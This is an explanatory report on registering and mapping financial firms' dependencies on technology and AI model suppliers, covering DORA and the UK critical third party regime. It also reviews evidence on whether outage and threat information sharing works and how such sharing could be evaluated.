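The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity anywhere in the world. The last two characters are check digits, calculated from the other 18, so a computer can catch most typing errors. A free public database links each code to the entity's official name, address and registration number.

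G20 leaders endorsed the plan for the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in June 2012. The first codes appeared that year under interim arrangements, and a foundation to run the system opened in 2014. More than two million entities now have an LEI. Adoption was fast mostly because regulators in the EU and elsewhere barred firms from trading certain products without one. Companies that did not need an LEI to trade often never got one.

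Even if every entity had had its own code in 2008, a creditor would still have needed to know that all 3,000 entities belonged to Lehman. The database began to record parent companies only in 2017. In 2019 the FSB found that coverage was still low outside securities and derivatives markets, and that many entities had not named a parent, sometimes because they were allowed to withhold it for legal or confidentiality reasons. Entries may also be out of date, because companies have to renew them every year and many don't.

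### Trade repositories

In September 2009 the G20 agreed that firms should report all privately negotiated derivatives to trade repositories, central databases that regulators can search. Reporting to the main US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), started at the end of 2012, and the EU followed in February 2014.

The early data was close to useless. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said the agency's programs crashed when loading it. He also said staff could not find the "London Whale" trades, on which JPMorgan had lost about $6 billion the year before. Firms had filled in the fields differently because the rules had not specified the format tightly enough.

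In Europe both parties to a trade had to report it, and each could choose its own repository. A regulator could match the two reports only if they carried the same trade number, and often they did not. Suppose bank X owes bank Y $100 million on some trades and Y owes X $90 million on others. If one contract lets them offset these debts, X owes Y only $10 million. A regulator who adds up the trades without knowing the parties' names will get $190 million. If the two banks also use different repositories and their reports don't match, each trade is counted twice and the total is $380 million.

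Congress also created an obstacle by requiring foreign regulators to promise to cover a US repository's legal costs before they could see its data. Many could not lawfully make such a promise, and Congress dropped the requirement only in 2015. International regulators agreed on a common way to number trades in 2017, but in 2021 the EU's markets authority was still finding millions of trades that it could not pair. The EU's current reporting format, which builds on the 2017 agreement, took effect in April 2024.

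### The Office of Financial Research

In July 2010, the US Congress also set up the Office of Financial Research inside the Treasury to look at the whole financial system, and gave it the power to demand data from financial companies. The office helped develop the LEI, and it publishes research and measures of financial stress.

The office has been much slower to fill gaps. Lehman had financed itself largely through repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds. The office began collecting daily data on one part of the repo market in 2019, but didn't start on the part where firms deal directly with each other until December 2024, more than 14 years after Congress created the office. The delay was partly political. The office had no confirmed director until 2013, the House of Representatives voted in 2017 to abolish it, and its staff then shrank sharply. An organization that works to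 prevent crises has trouble defending its budget because its successes are hard to see, and a register of AI suppliers could easily have the same problem.

### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, showed in March 2021 how much the reforms after the 2008 crisis had left out. It made most of its bets through total return swaps. In such a swap, a bank typically buys shares and passes the gains and losses on to the client, who pays a fee and puts up a deposit. The bank appears as the shareholder, so other investors can't see the client.

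Archegos held similar swaps at several banks. If five banks each hold 10% of a company's shares for the same client, each may think it could sell them easily in an emergency. But together they hold half the company, and they would all be selling at once. Prosecutors later said that Archegos had controlled more than half the shares of the media company ViacomCBS. When ViacomCBS's share price fell, Archegos could not pay the banks what it owed, and they rushed to sell. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. In 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud, partly for misleading the banks about his positions.

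Congress had ordered the reporting of these swaps in 2010. It gave the CFTC authority over most derivatives but gave authority over swaps on single securities to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which took much longer to write its rules. Reporting to SEC repositories began on 8 November 2021, more than seven months after Archegos collapsed.

Earlier reporting might not have prevented the losses. The SEC would have had the data, but the banks still would not have seen one another's positions. Somebody at the SEC would have had to add up the swaps, notice the problem and act on it within weeks. The EU already had data on some of Archegos's trades. Its markets authority later showed that analysts could have used this data to follow the build-up, but no public warning came in time. A register needs people who check it regularly and have the authority to call someone about a problem.

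### The EU's register of technology suppliers

DORA, the EU law that sets banks' deadlines for reporting outages, applies this approach to technology. Every financial firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and give it to its supervisor, normally once a year. The register's 15 linked tables cover the contracts, the suppliers, the business functions that depend on them and how hard each supplier would be to replace.

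The register's design clearly drew on experience with the trade repositories, since its format was fixed before firms began reporting and about 1,000 firms took part in a trial in 2024. Only 6.5% of their registers passed all 116 quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. The European supervisory authorities had wanted every supplier to have a legal entity identifier (LEI), but the European Commission insisted that firms could use an EU company number instead for suppliers registered in the EU. One supplier can therefore appear under two codes, which someone has to match.

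The authorities start from the data in the registers when they choose which suppliers to supervise directly as critical third parties, and they published the first list on 18 November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists the four criteria for the choice: the damage that a supplier's failure would do, the importance of the firms that rely on it, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

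The list has 19 suppliers, including cloud companies, data centers, network operators and makers of financial software. A lead overseer can demand information from suppliers, inspect them and make recommendations. It can fine a supplier that withholds information, but it can't order one to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell banks to stop using a supplier, but that threat is hard to believe when the supplier is one of the three largest cloud companies.

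Many of the suppliers are also American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators could still have limited control over cloud providers. For example, regulators can inspect an office in Dublin, but the people who decide how to test a network update may work in Seattle.

The new data is starting to show how much suppliers matter. According to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026), the first annual report on incidents under DORA attributes a third of technology failures to outside suppliers. The European Central Bank (ECB) found that only about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at a supplier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). The figures presumably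 differ because they cover different firms and incidents. Both may also be too low, because a bank can blame a supplier only if it knows that the supplier failed.

### The UK regime

The UK's rules for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025, but for a year and a half they applied to no suppliers. The Treasury designates the suppliers, usually after a regulator recommends them. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* describes a process that includes about three months of discussion with the supplier. Oversight of the first four, which are units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, began on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

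On 17 November 2026 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which mainly supply financial data, software and payment services, to its list of critical third parties. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the government expects the total to stay small. Oversight covers only those of a supplier's services that the financial system depends on.

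The UK approach has a clear advantage for mapping because it requires designated suppliers to document, within 12 months, the people, technology and subcontractors behind their critical services. A bank can't produce that information because it doesn't know what its cloud company relies on.

### Has either regime designated an AI model provider?

No company that mainly develops AI models is on either list. On 2 December 2026, officials at a conference in Paris said these companies would probably meet the EU's criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but the officials gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

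Google develops one of the leading models, and both regimes oversee its cloud business. Microsoft and Amazon sell other companies' models through their clouds. Whether an overseer examines these models depends on which services it counts as critical. If it examines only storage and computing, a bank that buys a model from a supervised company could get little benefit from the supervision.

Authorities could underestimate how many banks rely on one AI developer when banks buy its models through a cloud provider. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud will list Amazon as its supplier and may not list Anthropic further down the supply chain. The EU's 19 types of technology service also don't include AI models, so the bank would probably file Claude under software or platforms.

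Authorities elsewhere know even less. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report to the G20, covers how authorities track the use of AI. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), most authorities are at an "early stage" of this tracking, and dependence on suppliers is among the hardest things for them to monitor because they have little data and companies disclose little.

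The report lists direct indicators that authorities could collect and proxies to use when they can't. A direct indicator might be the number of banks that use a given model for a critical function, and a proxy might be how often banks mention a developer in public filings. FSB (2025) also describes a case study of the AI supply chain that looks at how critical the suppliers are, how concentrated the market is and how easily customers could switch. These criteria resemble the EU's tests for designation, so one set of data could serve both purposes, although the FSB's advice is not binding.

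A year later the ECB was still asking for better data. In November 2026 it published a paper warning that banks and funds rely on a small group of AI model and cloud providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The ECB recommended that financial firms map these dependencies and arrange fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, as Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports.

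### Ten firms, three models and two clouds

A hypothetical example shows what a dependency map must contain. Ten financial firms of equal size each buy an AI model from one of three providers.

| Firms | Model provider | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A | North |
| 5 to 7 | B | North |
| 8 to 10 | C | South |

A failure at North could affect seven of the ten firms, because model providers A and B both run on it. A supervisor who asks each firm only for its model provider would miss this shared dependence and see only that the largest provider, A, serves 40% of the market, so its failure would leave six firms running.

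Two firms picked at random have a 27% chance of sharing a model provider (12 of the 45 possible pairs) and a 53% chance of sharing a cloud provider (24 pairs). A failure at a shared provider would hit both firms.

The supervisor can find the 70% only if the register has certain fields. The table lists them and compares them with the EU's register.

| Field | What goes wrong without it | In the EU register? |
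|---|---|---|
| Code for the customer | Nobody can combine entries for the same firm | Yes |
| Business function, and how critical it is | A tool that takes meeting notes counts as much as one that screens payments | Yes |
| Code for the direct supplier | A appears under three spellings and looks like three small companies | Yes |
| Each supplier further down, in order | North is invisible, and the highest figure is 40% | Only for critical functions |
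| Parent company of each supplier | A rents from North's Irish subsidiary and B from its American parent, so North looks like two clouds serving 40% and 30% | For direct suppliers |
| Region or data center | Firms in different regions seem to share a risk that they don't | Country only |
| Backup, and what the backup runs on | A useless backup looks like protection | Name of an alternative, but not its suppliers |
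| Date someone last checked the entry | Old contracts look current | One date for the whole register |

The backup field deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose that A's four customers keep B as their backup and B's three customers keep A. Every firm can tell its supervisor that it has a backup, but none of the seven backups would work if North failed. If all seven firms had chosen C instead, C would go from three customers to ten within minutes and might well fail too. No firm could discover this risk on its own, because it depends on which backups the others have chosen.

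The 70% is also an upper limit, because A may run on several clouds or be able to move traffic to another region, as OpenAI did in July 2026. A register could include each supplier's estimate of the share of traffic it can move within an hour. These estimates would probably be optimistic, but an overseer could ask suppliers to demonstrate the move in an exercise.

Firms 1 to 7 may not know about North. It would be simpler if A and B each filed a list of their own suppliers once and the supervisor combined those two filings with the ten from the firms. The need for these filings is the strongest practical argument for designating AI developers, because without designation nobody can require them to report their suppliers.

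### Cost, stale data and security

DORA covers more than 20,000 financial firms. If each spends ten working days a year on its register at €500 a day (a guess for illustration), the total is €100 million a year. Small firms have the most reason to complain, since their entries rarely change anyone's view of the system. Firms and others asked for changes to make DORA more practical at an EU meeting in October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026). A register for AI could start with the largest firms and the model developers. This would probably capture most of the concentration at a small fraction of the cost.

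Stale data is a bigger problem for AI than for banking software, because AI companies change suppliers quickly. If suppliers updated a register every March, it would still have lacked Anthropic's May 2026 deal for the Memphis data center during the September outages, and the deal could end before the next update. It would be reasonable to require a handful of critical suppliers to update the register within a month of any large change, while everyone else could keep filing once a year.

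Holding the map is also a security risk, because an attacker who wanted to disrupt ten banks could learn from it that breaking into North would affect seven of them. Listing the large clouds adds little risk, since their importance is well known, but there is a real risk in identifying an obscure supplier that nobody thinks to protect or giving the addresses of particular buildings.

The US has already had this argument over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of stock trades that the SEC ordered after a sudden market crash in 2010. It took more than a decade to complete and costs well over $100 million a year. After prolonged complaints that hackers could steal investors' details, the SEC decided in 2025 to stop requiring their names and addresses. That was sensible, since regulators can ask a broker for a name when they need one.

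A register of suppliers can't leave out names, because its purpose is to match them. But the authorities can hold the building codes separately, record who looks at the data and publish only totals. They also don't have to show anyone the map during an outage. If North fails, the supervisor can search for it and send seven firms the same message: "A supplier behind your AI service is down, and your backup may use it too."

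## What the evidence says sharing achieves

Nobody seems to have measured whether warnings about AI outages help the firms that receive them. The nearest evidence comes from economic theory, audits and measurements of cybersecurity sharing, and studies of banks that share records on their borrowers. Only the banking studies measure effects on losses.

### Why firms stay silent even when sharing would pay

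Suppose ten firms can each report a failure at a cost of $10,000, and each report is worth $3,000 to each of the other nine firms. If all ten report, each firm gets $27,000 in value from the others' reports and ends up $17,000 better off. But a firm that stays silent while the rest report still gets the $27,000 and pays nothing, which economists call free riding. Each firm saves $10,000 by staying silent whatever the others do, so no firm reports and they all miss out on the $17,000 gain.

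One remedy is to let only contributors read the reports. A firm that doesn't report then gets nothing, while one that does gains a net 17 if the other nine also report. A new center with this rule needs at least five firms to commit together, because reporting costs a firm 10, and the reports it gets in return are worth 9 if three others contribute and 12 if four do. The rule also encourages empty reports. If a firm can get access with a report that costs 1 and contains no useful information, it will probably send that one.

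*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models how sharing affects the security budgets of two firms. Each firm chooses how much to spend to minimize the total of its spending and its expected loss from a breach, and benefits from whatever fraction of its security work the other firm shares. In the simplest version, a dollar of shared work is as useful to a firm as a dollar of its own. If each firm would spend $100 alone and each shares half its work, each needs to spend only $66.67 to be equally secure, because the other firm's shared work provides the remaining $33.33 worth.

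In other versions of the model, security sometimes rises, but it falls when a partner's information makes a firm's own spending so much less useful that the firm cuts back too far. In one example, a firm's chance of a breach goes up from 0.185% to 0.194% after its partner starts sharing. The firm still gains, because it saves more on security than it loses through breaches. Its customers may not benefit, since the firm's calculation leaves out their losses.

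The model also shows why sharing agreements are unstable. If one firm stops sharing while the other still shares half, the first needs to spend only 50 and the second goes back to spending 100. Both firms have this incentive, so the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a sharing center could charge each member for the other members' losses and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. That would work in theory, but the center would have to know what every failure cost every member, and AI companies are unlikely to provide those figures.

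*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds customers to the model and reaches a more hopeful result. Two competing firms decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. Customers trust a firm more when they know its competitor is sharing security information, so sharing can increase demand for both. In this model, when one firm shares or invests more, the other does too. The effect is stronger for large firms and for firms whose products are close substitutes.

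Some of that gain comes at customers' expense, because sharing also softens price competition. The result also depends on sharing that raises the other firm's sales. If sharing lowers them, the two firms share nothing. Shared information can also leak. Gal-Or and Ghose mention a security company that cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center, in January 2003, after accusing it of passing information about software flaws to third parties.

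Both papers are mathematical models and contain no data on real firms. Which model fits AI outages better depends largely on which assumption about customers is closer to the truth. Gordon and colleagues assume that a firm's profits don't change when the other firm has a breach, and they acknowledge that a firm that profits from a rival's trouble has a reason not to help. AI providers may have that reason, since people who can't reach one chatbot often try another. But a hospital deciding whether to rely on AI at all may be reassured that the providers warn each other.

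### Audits of Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing, the US government's exchange for cyber threat indicators, is one of the few sharing systems that outsiders have audited repeatedly. The figures below come from the latest audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

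| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume rises and falls mostly with the decisions of one or two contributors. It fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022 because one federal agency stopped sharing. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the previous audit as attributing this to unspecified security concerns about moving data from the agency's own system. It then rose almost tenfold in 2024, after a private security platform joined in March and began passing on its clients' data. That platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.4 million. (The Congressional Research Service's statement that most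 indicators come from government agencies fits the years before 2022 better.)

Participation has fallen by 65% since 2020. According to The Record's report on the previous audit, the inspector general partly blames CISA, the agency in charge, for having no strategy to recruit and keep members. Free riding may also contribute, since participants can receive indicators without sharing any.

Sharing more indicators doesn't make them useful. An earlier audit covered 2019 and 2020, when the exchange was growing quickly. It found that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. The exchange costs about $1 million a month to run. Its cost per indicator fell from about $11 in 2023 to a little over $1 in 2024 because one company connected its system and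 added many more indicators. That drop doesn't show whether the exchange stopped more attacks.

The auditors asked 135 participants for feedback. Only 10 replied, all private organizations, and they said the exchange was useful and effective. Their views can't be assumed to represent the other 125, especially since satisfied users may be more likely to answer. The DHS Office of Inspector General also concluded that CISA had met the requirements of the 2015 Act. An audit of this kind can establish whether an agency followed the law and how much data it exchanged, but not how many break-ins the data prevented, because there is no record of what recipients did with the data or what would have happened without it.

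### How little threat feeds overlap

Many organizations also use threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators. Some are free and others are expensive. Combining feeds would add little if most of them contained the same indicators.

Cybersecurity threat feeds have very little in common. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, checked 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 of malware signatures every hour from December 2017 to July 2018, and sorted the addresses by kind of threat. Among addresses scanning the internet for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses guessing passwords and over 97% for the other four kinds of threat.

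Even expensive threat intelligence feeds seem to overlap little. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where a subscription costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds. When an indicator did appear in both, the second vendor listed it about a month after the first, on average.

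Low overlap between vendors' lists can mean that each vendor sees very little. Suppose each of two vendors finds a random 5% of the addresses an attacker uses. About 5% of one vendor's list will then also be on the other's, and the two together will know just under 10% of the addresses. A customer would need 14 such vendors to know half of them. On this reading, sharing can help a lot, because almost every new contributor adds new addresses.

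But vendors don't search at random. One may have many clients in banking and the other in energy, so each may know most of the addresses that threaten its own clients. Some entries are also wrong. Li and colleagues found that 21 of the 47 address feeds they studied included addresses belonging to popular websites, and a firm that blocked these would cut off its own staff from those sites. Li and colleagues could only set an upper limit on each feed's accuracy, because no one has a complete list of malicious addresses to check it against.

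Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals, mostly in the Netherlands, whose organizations buy the feeds. They cared more about saving their analysts' time than about detecting every threat. They preferred a small, well-chosen feed to a large one full of errors, and judged feeds mostly by rules of thumb. An AI outage center should expect the same from its members.

How quickly threat information is shared depends on its type. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 6 million records in the STIX format from ten public sources. About 72% of the malicious web addresses appeared in these sources on or before the day they reached VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links with many security scanners. Malware signatures arrived much more slowly, and the paper cites research showing that 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours.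 The records were also rarely ready to use, since only 0.09% of the indicators included a rule that a firm's software could apply to detect an attack.

AI may shorten the useful life of an indicator further. The November 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity by the GAO, Congress's audit office, describes an attacker who used several AI agents that June to test malicious code against security products and refine ways of evading them. If attackers can produce a new version of a program that easily, a signature of the old version won't protect anyone for long. The experts GAO consulted called for more data sharing, but that is their judgment, not a measurement of what sharing achieves.

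### The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition

In March 2020, a group of security professionals founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which let anyone join and published a free list of malicious websites for anyone to block. More than 4,000 people and organizations signed up within three months. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined openly as researchers and tracked the list until July, as they report in *Helping hands* (2022).

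Of the 738 people admitted to the group for submitting indicators, only 47 submitted any, and ten of those made 90% of the contributions. The two most active contributors submitted on a fixed schedule. In PhishTank, an older volunteer project that collects fraudulent websites, ten people similarly made about 70% of the submissions. Some people do contribute without any reward, so the ten-firm example is too pessimistic. But a scheme that relies on them can collapse when a few lose interest, and activity in the coalition peaked about a week and a half after it started.

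Only 5.14% of the sites that volunteers submitted reached the list. To avoid blocking legitimate sites, the organizers automatically approved a site only if at least ten of VirusTotal's scanners had already flagged it as malicious. The list had few errors, but most of its entries were ordinary fraud sites that commercial sources had supplied. More of the listed sites had "whatsapp" in their names than had any word connected with the pandemic.

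The researchers then checked whether the coalition listed sites before existing defenses, such as browser warnings and the companies that register website names, acted against them. Someone else had acted first on 58.4% of all listed sites, but on only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The coalition therefore added the most where the threat was new, but its approval rule kept many of the new sites off the list.

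This is better evidence than a count of indicators because it compares the list with what defenders would have had anyway, but it doesn't show how many people the list protected. More than 60,000 internet addresses were downloading the list by May 2020, but a download doesn't prove that anyone blocked a site, and the study had no comparison group of organizations without the list. Bouwman and colleagues describe research on the effects of large sharing arrangements as extremely sparse, and later audits and feed studies have done little to change that.

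### What credit registries do to defaults

Finance has better data because lenders record every missed payment. Public credit registries and private credit bureaus let other lenders see those records. Credit bureaus commonly require lenders to contribute their own records before they can see anyone else's, which solves the ten-firm problem.

Tullio Jappelli and Marco Pagano compared around 40 countries in *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* (2002). Where lenders shared information, banks lent more relative to the size of the economy, and credit risk was lower. It made little difference whether a government or a private company ran the system. These results are encouraging, but a comparison of countries can't prove that sharing was the cause. A country with a good credit registry may also have better courts or more careful banks, and statistical adjustments can't remove all of these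 differences.

*Sharing Information in the Credit Market* (2013), by Antonio Doblas-Madrid and Raoul Minetti, comes closer to showing that sharing causes better repayment. It uses individual contracts from an American credit bureau for business lenders. Lenders joined at different times, so the researchers could compare borrowers' behavior before and after a lender gained access, while other lenders had not yet joined. Late payments and defaults fell after lenders joined, especially among firms that lenders otherwise knew little about. Lenders did not relax their guarantee requirements.

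This design controls for differences between countries and for anything that affects all lenders at once, such as a recession. Its main weakness is that lenders chose when to join. If a lender joined as part of a general effort to improve its lending, some of the fall in defaults may have come from other changes it made.

Credit registries reduce defaults in two ways. Lenders can avoid bad risks, and borrowers try harder to pay because other lenders will find out if they don't. The second effect requires the registry to identify borrowers by name. A public record of outages could put similar pressure on AI providers by showing customers which ones keep failing, but a confidential near-miss system can't, because customers don't see its reports.

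### When a warning makes everyone leave at once

Sharing bad news can also cause harm, even when the news is true. *Public Information and Coordination* (Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini, 2011) examines a case in Argentina. Until 1998, lenders could see one another's assessments only of borrowers with debts above a threshold. A reform removed the threshold, so they could see assessments of smaller borrowers too.

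The study examined lenders that had already privately given a borrower a bad rating. These lenders learned nothing new about the borrower from the reform, but they now knew that its other lenders would see the bad rating. Expecting those lenders to pull back, they cut their own lending, because a firm that loses its other loans is less likely to repay the one that remains. More firms got into financial trouble as a result. A change in the law forced the disclosure, so this is strong evidence that publicity itself caused the lenders to withdraw. It doesn't show that the registry did more harm than good overall, since the study focused on firms already close to trouble.

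A public outage notice could cause a similar rush. Suppose a provider has 1,000 business customers of equal size, and a fault in one region cuts off service to 100 of them. A rival has room for 150 more customers. If only the affected customers switch, the rival can serve them all. But if the provider announces only that its service is "degraded", another 200 customers may switch as a precaution, some of them because they expect the rival to fill up soon. The rival then has 300 new customers and room for half of them, and its existing customers may lose service too.

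A notice matters less in a total failure, because every customer's requests are failing and many will switch anyway. The risk that a notice sets off a rush to switch is greatest in partial failures, the most common kind in AI. No provider has confirmed such a rush.

The simplest remedy is a more precise notice. If the provider names the region, product and model that are failing, customers who don't use them can stay with the provider. Software that switches automatically could also wait if its own requests are still working. In the example, suppose the 100 affected customers switch at once, while each of the other 200 waits a random time of up to an hour before switching. If the fault lasts 14 minutes, as one of Anthropic's did in November, about 47 of the 200 will have switched when it ends. The rival then has 147 new customers, which it can just about handle.

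Private warnings can help members partly at the expense of non-members. If a sharing center warns only its members about an outage, they can take the rival's 150 places before anyone else knows, and non-members who arrive later find no room. This is a reason to publish a short notice soon after the members get theirs.

### Which findings carry over to accidental outages

Accidental outages differ from attacks in ways that affect what sharing achieves. No attacker is changing methods to evade detection, most outages end within hours, and a firm that reports one may learn something immediately.

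| Finding | Does it apply to accidental AI outages? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Firms free-ride on others' reports | Less during an outage, fully afterward | A firm that asks "is anyone else down?" gets an answer in return, but one that writes up the cause weeks later gets little |
| Firms that share may spend less on their own protection | Probably | A firm that expects a warning may keep less backup capacity |
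| A few members supply most of the information | Very likely | A handful of cloud companies and large customers see most failures |
| Sources barely overlap | No | Customers of one broken data center should report the same thing, and the overlap is how a center recognizes a common cause |
| Strict checking removes the newest information | Yes | A center that waits for ten confirmations will often be later than the status page |
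| Shared records reduce failures | Uncertain | Providers may respond to a public record, but many outages come from mistakes that no one intended |
| Shared bad news causes a rush to leave | Yes, where backup capacity is limited | Customers compete for the same spare machines |

The two cases differ most in free riding. In the ten-firm example, sending a report did not benefit the sender. If asking about an outage takes five minutes and saves an engineer an hour of looking for a fault in the wrong place, the firm will ask without a rule requiring it. A center could therefore leave live outage reports open to all members and share detailed write-ups only with members who contribute some.

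The checking rule needs a compromise. A center could send a message labeled unconfirmed once two or three members report the same failure, and a second message when the supplier confirms it. The coalition's main list had no such option, and the coalition discontinued a separate list of unchecked sites.

### How an evaluator could measure the benefit

The effects of sharing are easier to measure for outages because investigators often find out later what happened. An evaluator can then check whether a warning was right, which is seldom possible for a list of suspicious addresses.

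The evaluator also needs a comparison group. A new center could admit firms in stages, as in the credit bureau study, and improve on that study by choosing the order by lottery. If 20 firms join in January and another 20 in July, the second group shows how the first would have fared without the center in the first half of the year. If six shared outages each hit ten firms in each group, the evaluator has 60 observations per group, but firms in the same outage have similar experiences, so the evidence is closer to six cases than to 60. The evaluator should also check whether members gained by taking backup capacity from the firms still waiting to join.

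**Time to recognize a common cause** is the most direct measure for live sharing. It runs from the first effect on users until a firm correctly concludes that the fault is at a particular shared supplier. In the Azure outage of July 2026, the database company MongoDB posted that it had identified the problem 1 hour and 54 minutes after the failure began, which gives a rough baseline. The evaluator should use the median and include firms that never identified the cause, because omitting them would make the center look faster than it is.

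A center could be very fast by attributing every outage to a shared cause, so speed means little unless its warnings are also accurate. Suppose 10 of 100 outages in a year have a shared cause, and the center issues 15 warnings of a shared cause, of which 8 are right. It has caught 80% of the shared outages, but almost half its warnings were false alarms. An evaluator should report both numbers. Li and colleagues use similar measures for threat feeds, which they call coverage and accuracy. They also measure latency, the delay between an indicator's first appearance in any feed and its appearance in the feed under study.

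**The share of warnings acted on** shows whether the information was useful to the people who received it. Acting could mean moving traffic, checking a backup or postponing a software update. The audits of the government's exchange show how easily this measure can fail when too few firms reply. If 200 firms receive a warning, 60 reply and 45 of those say they acted, the true share could be anywhere from 22.5% to 92.5%, depending on what the other 140 did. A one-click reply in the warning would help, as would following up with a random sample of the firms that don't answer. The form should also let a firm reply that it checked and had no need to act, since that can be a good use of a warning too.

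A high share of firms acting on a warning isn't always a good result. If seven firms all respond by moving to the same small provider, they may all be worse off. It would be better to also record how many minutes of service each firm lost.

**Repeat failures** are the best test of post-incident reports and near-miss systems. The evaluator counts how often a member suffers an outage from a cause that another member had already described, such as a deployment tool that miscounts an hour when the clocks change. The count should fall if sharing works, but it may rise at first because better reports help a center recognize more repeats. People who don't know which firms are members should therefore decide what counts as the same cause and apply the same standard to outages from before the center opened.

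An evaluator would need several years of records, or data from several centers, to tell a real improvement from luck, because the number of repeat failures will be small. For example, 40 firms might have six repeat failures in the year before they join and three in the year after. Even if sharing made no difference and each of the nine failures was equally likely to fall in either year, the count would drop by half or more about a quarter of the time.
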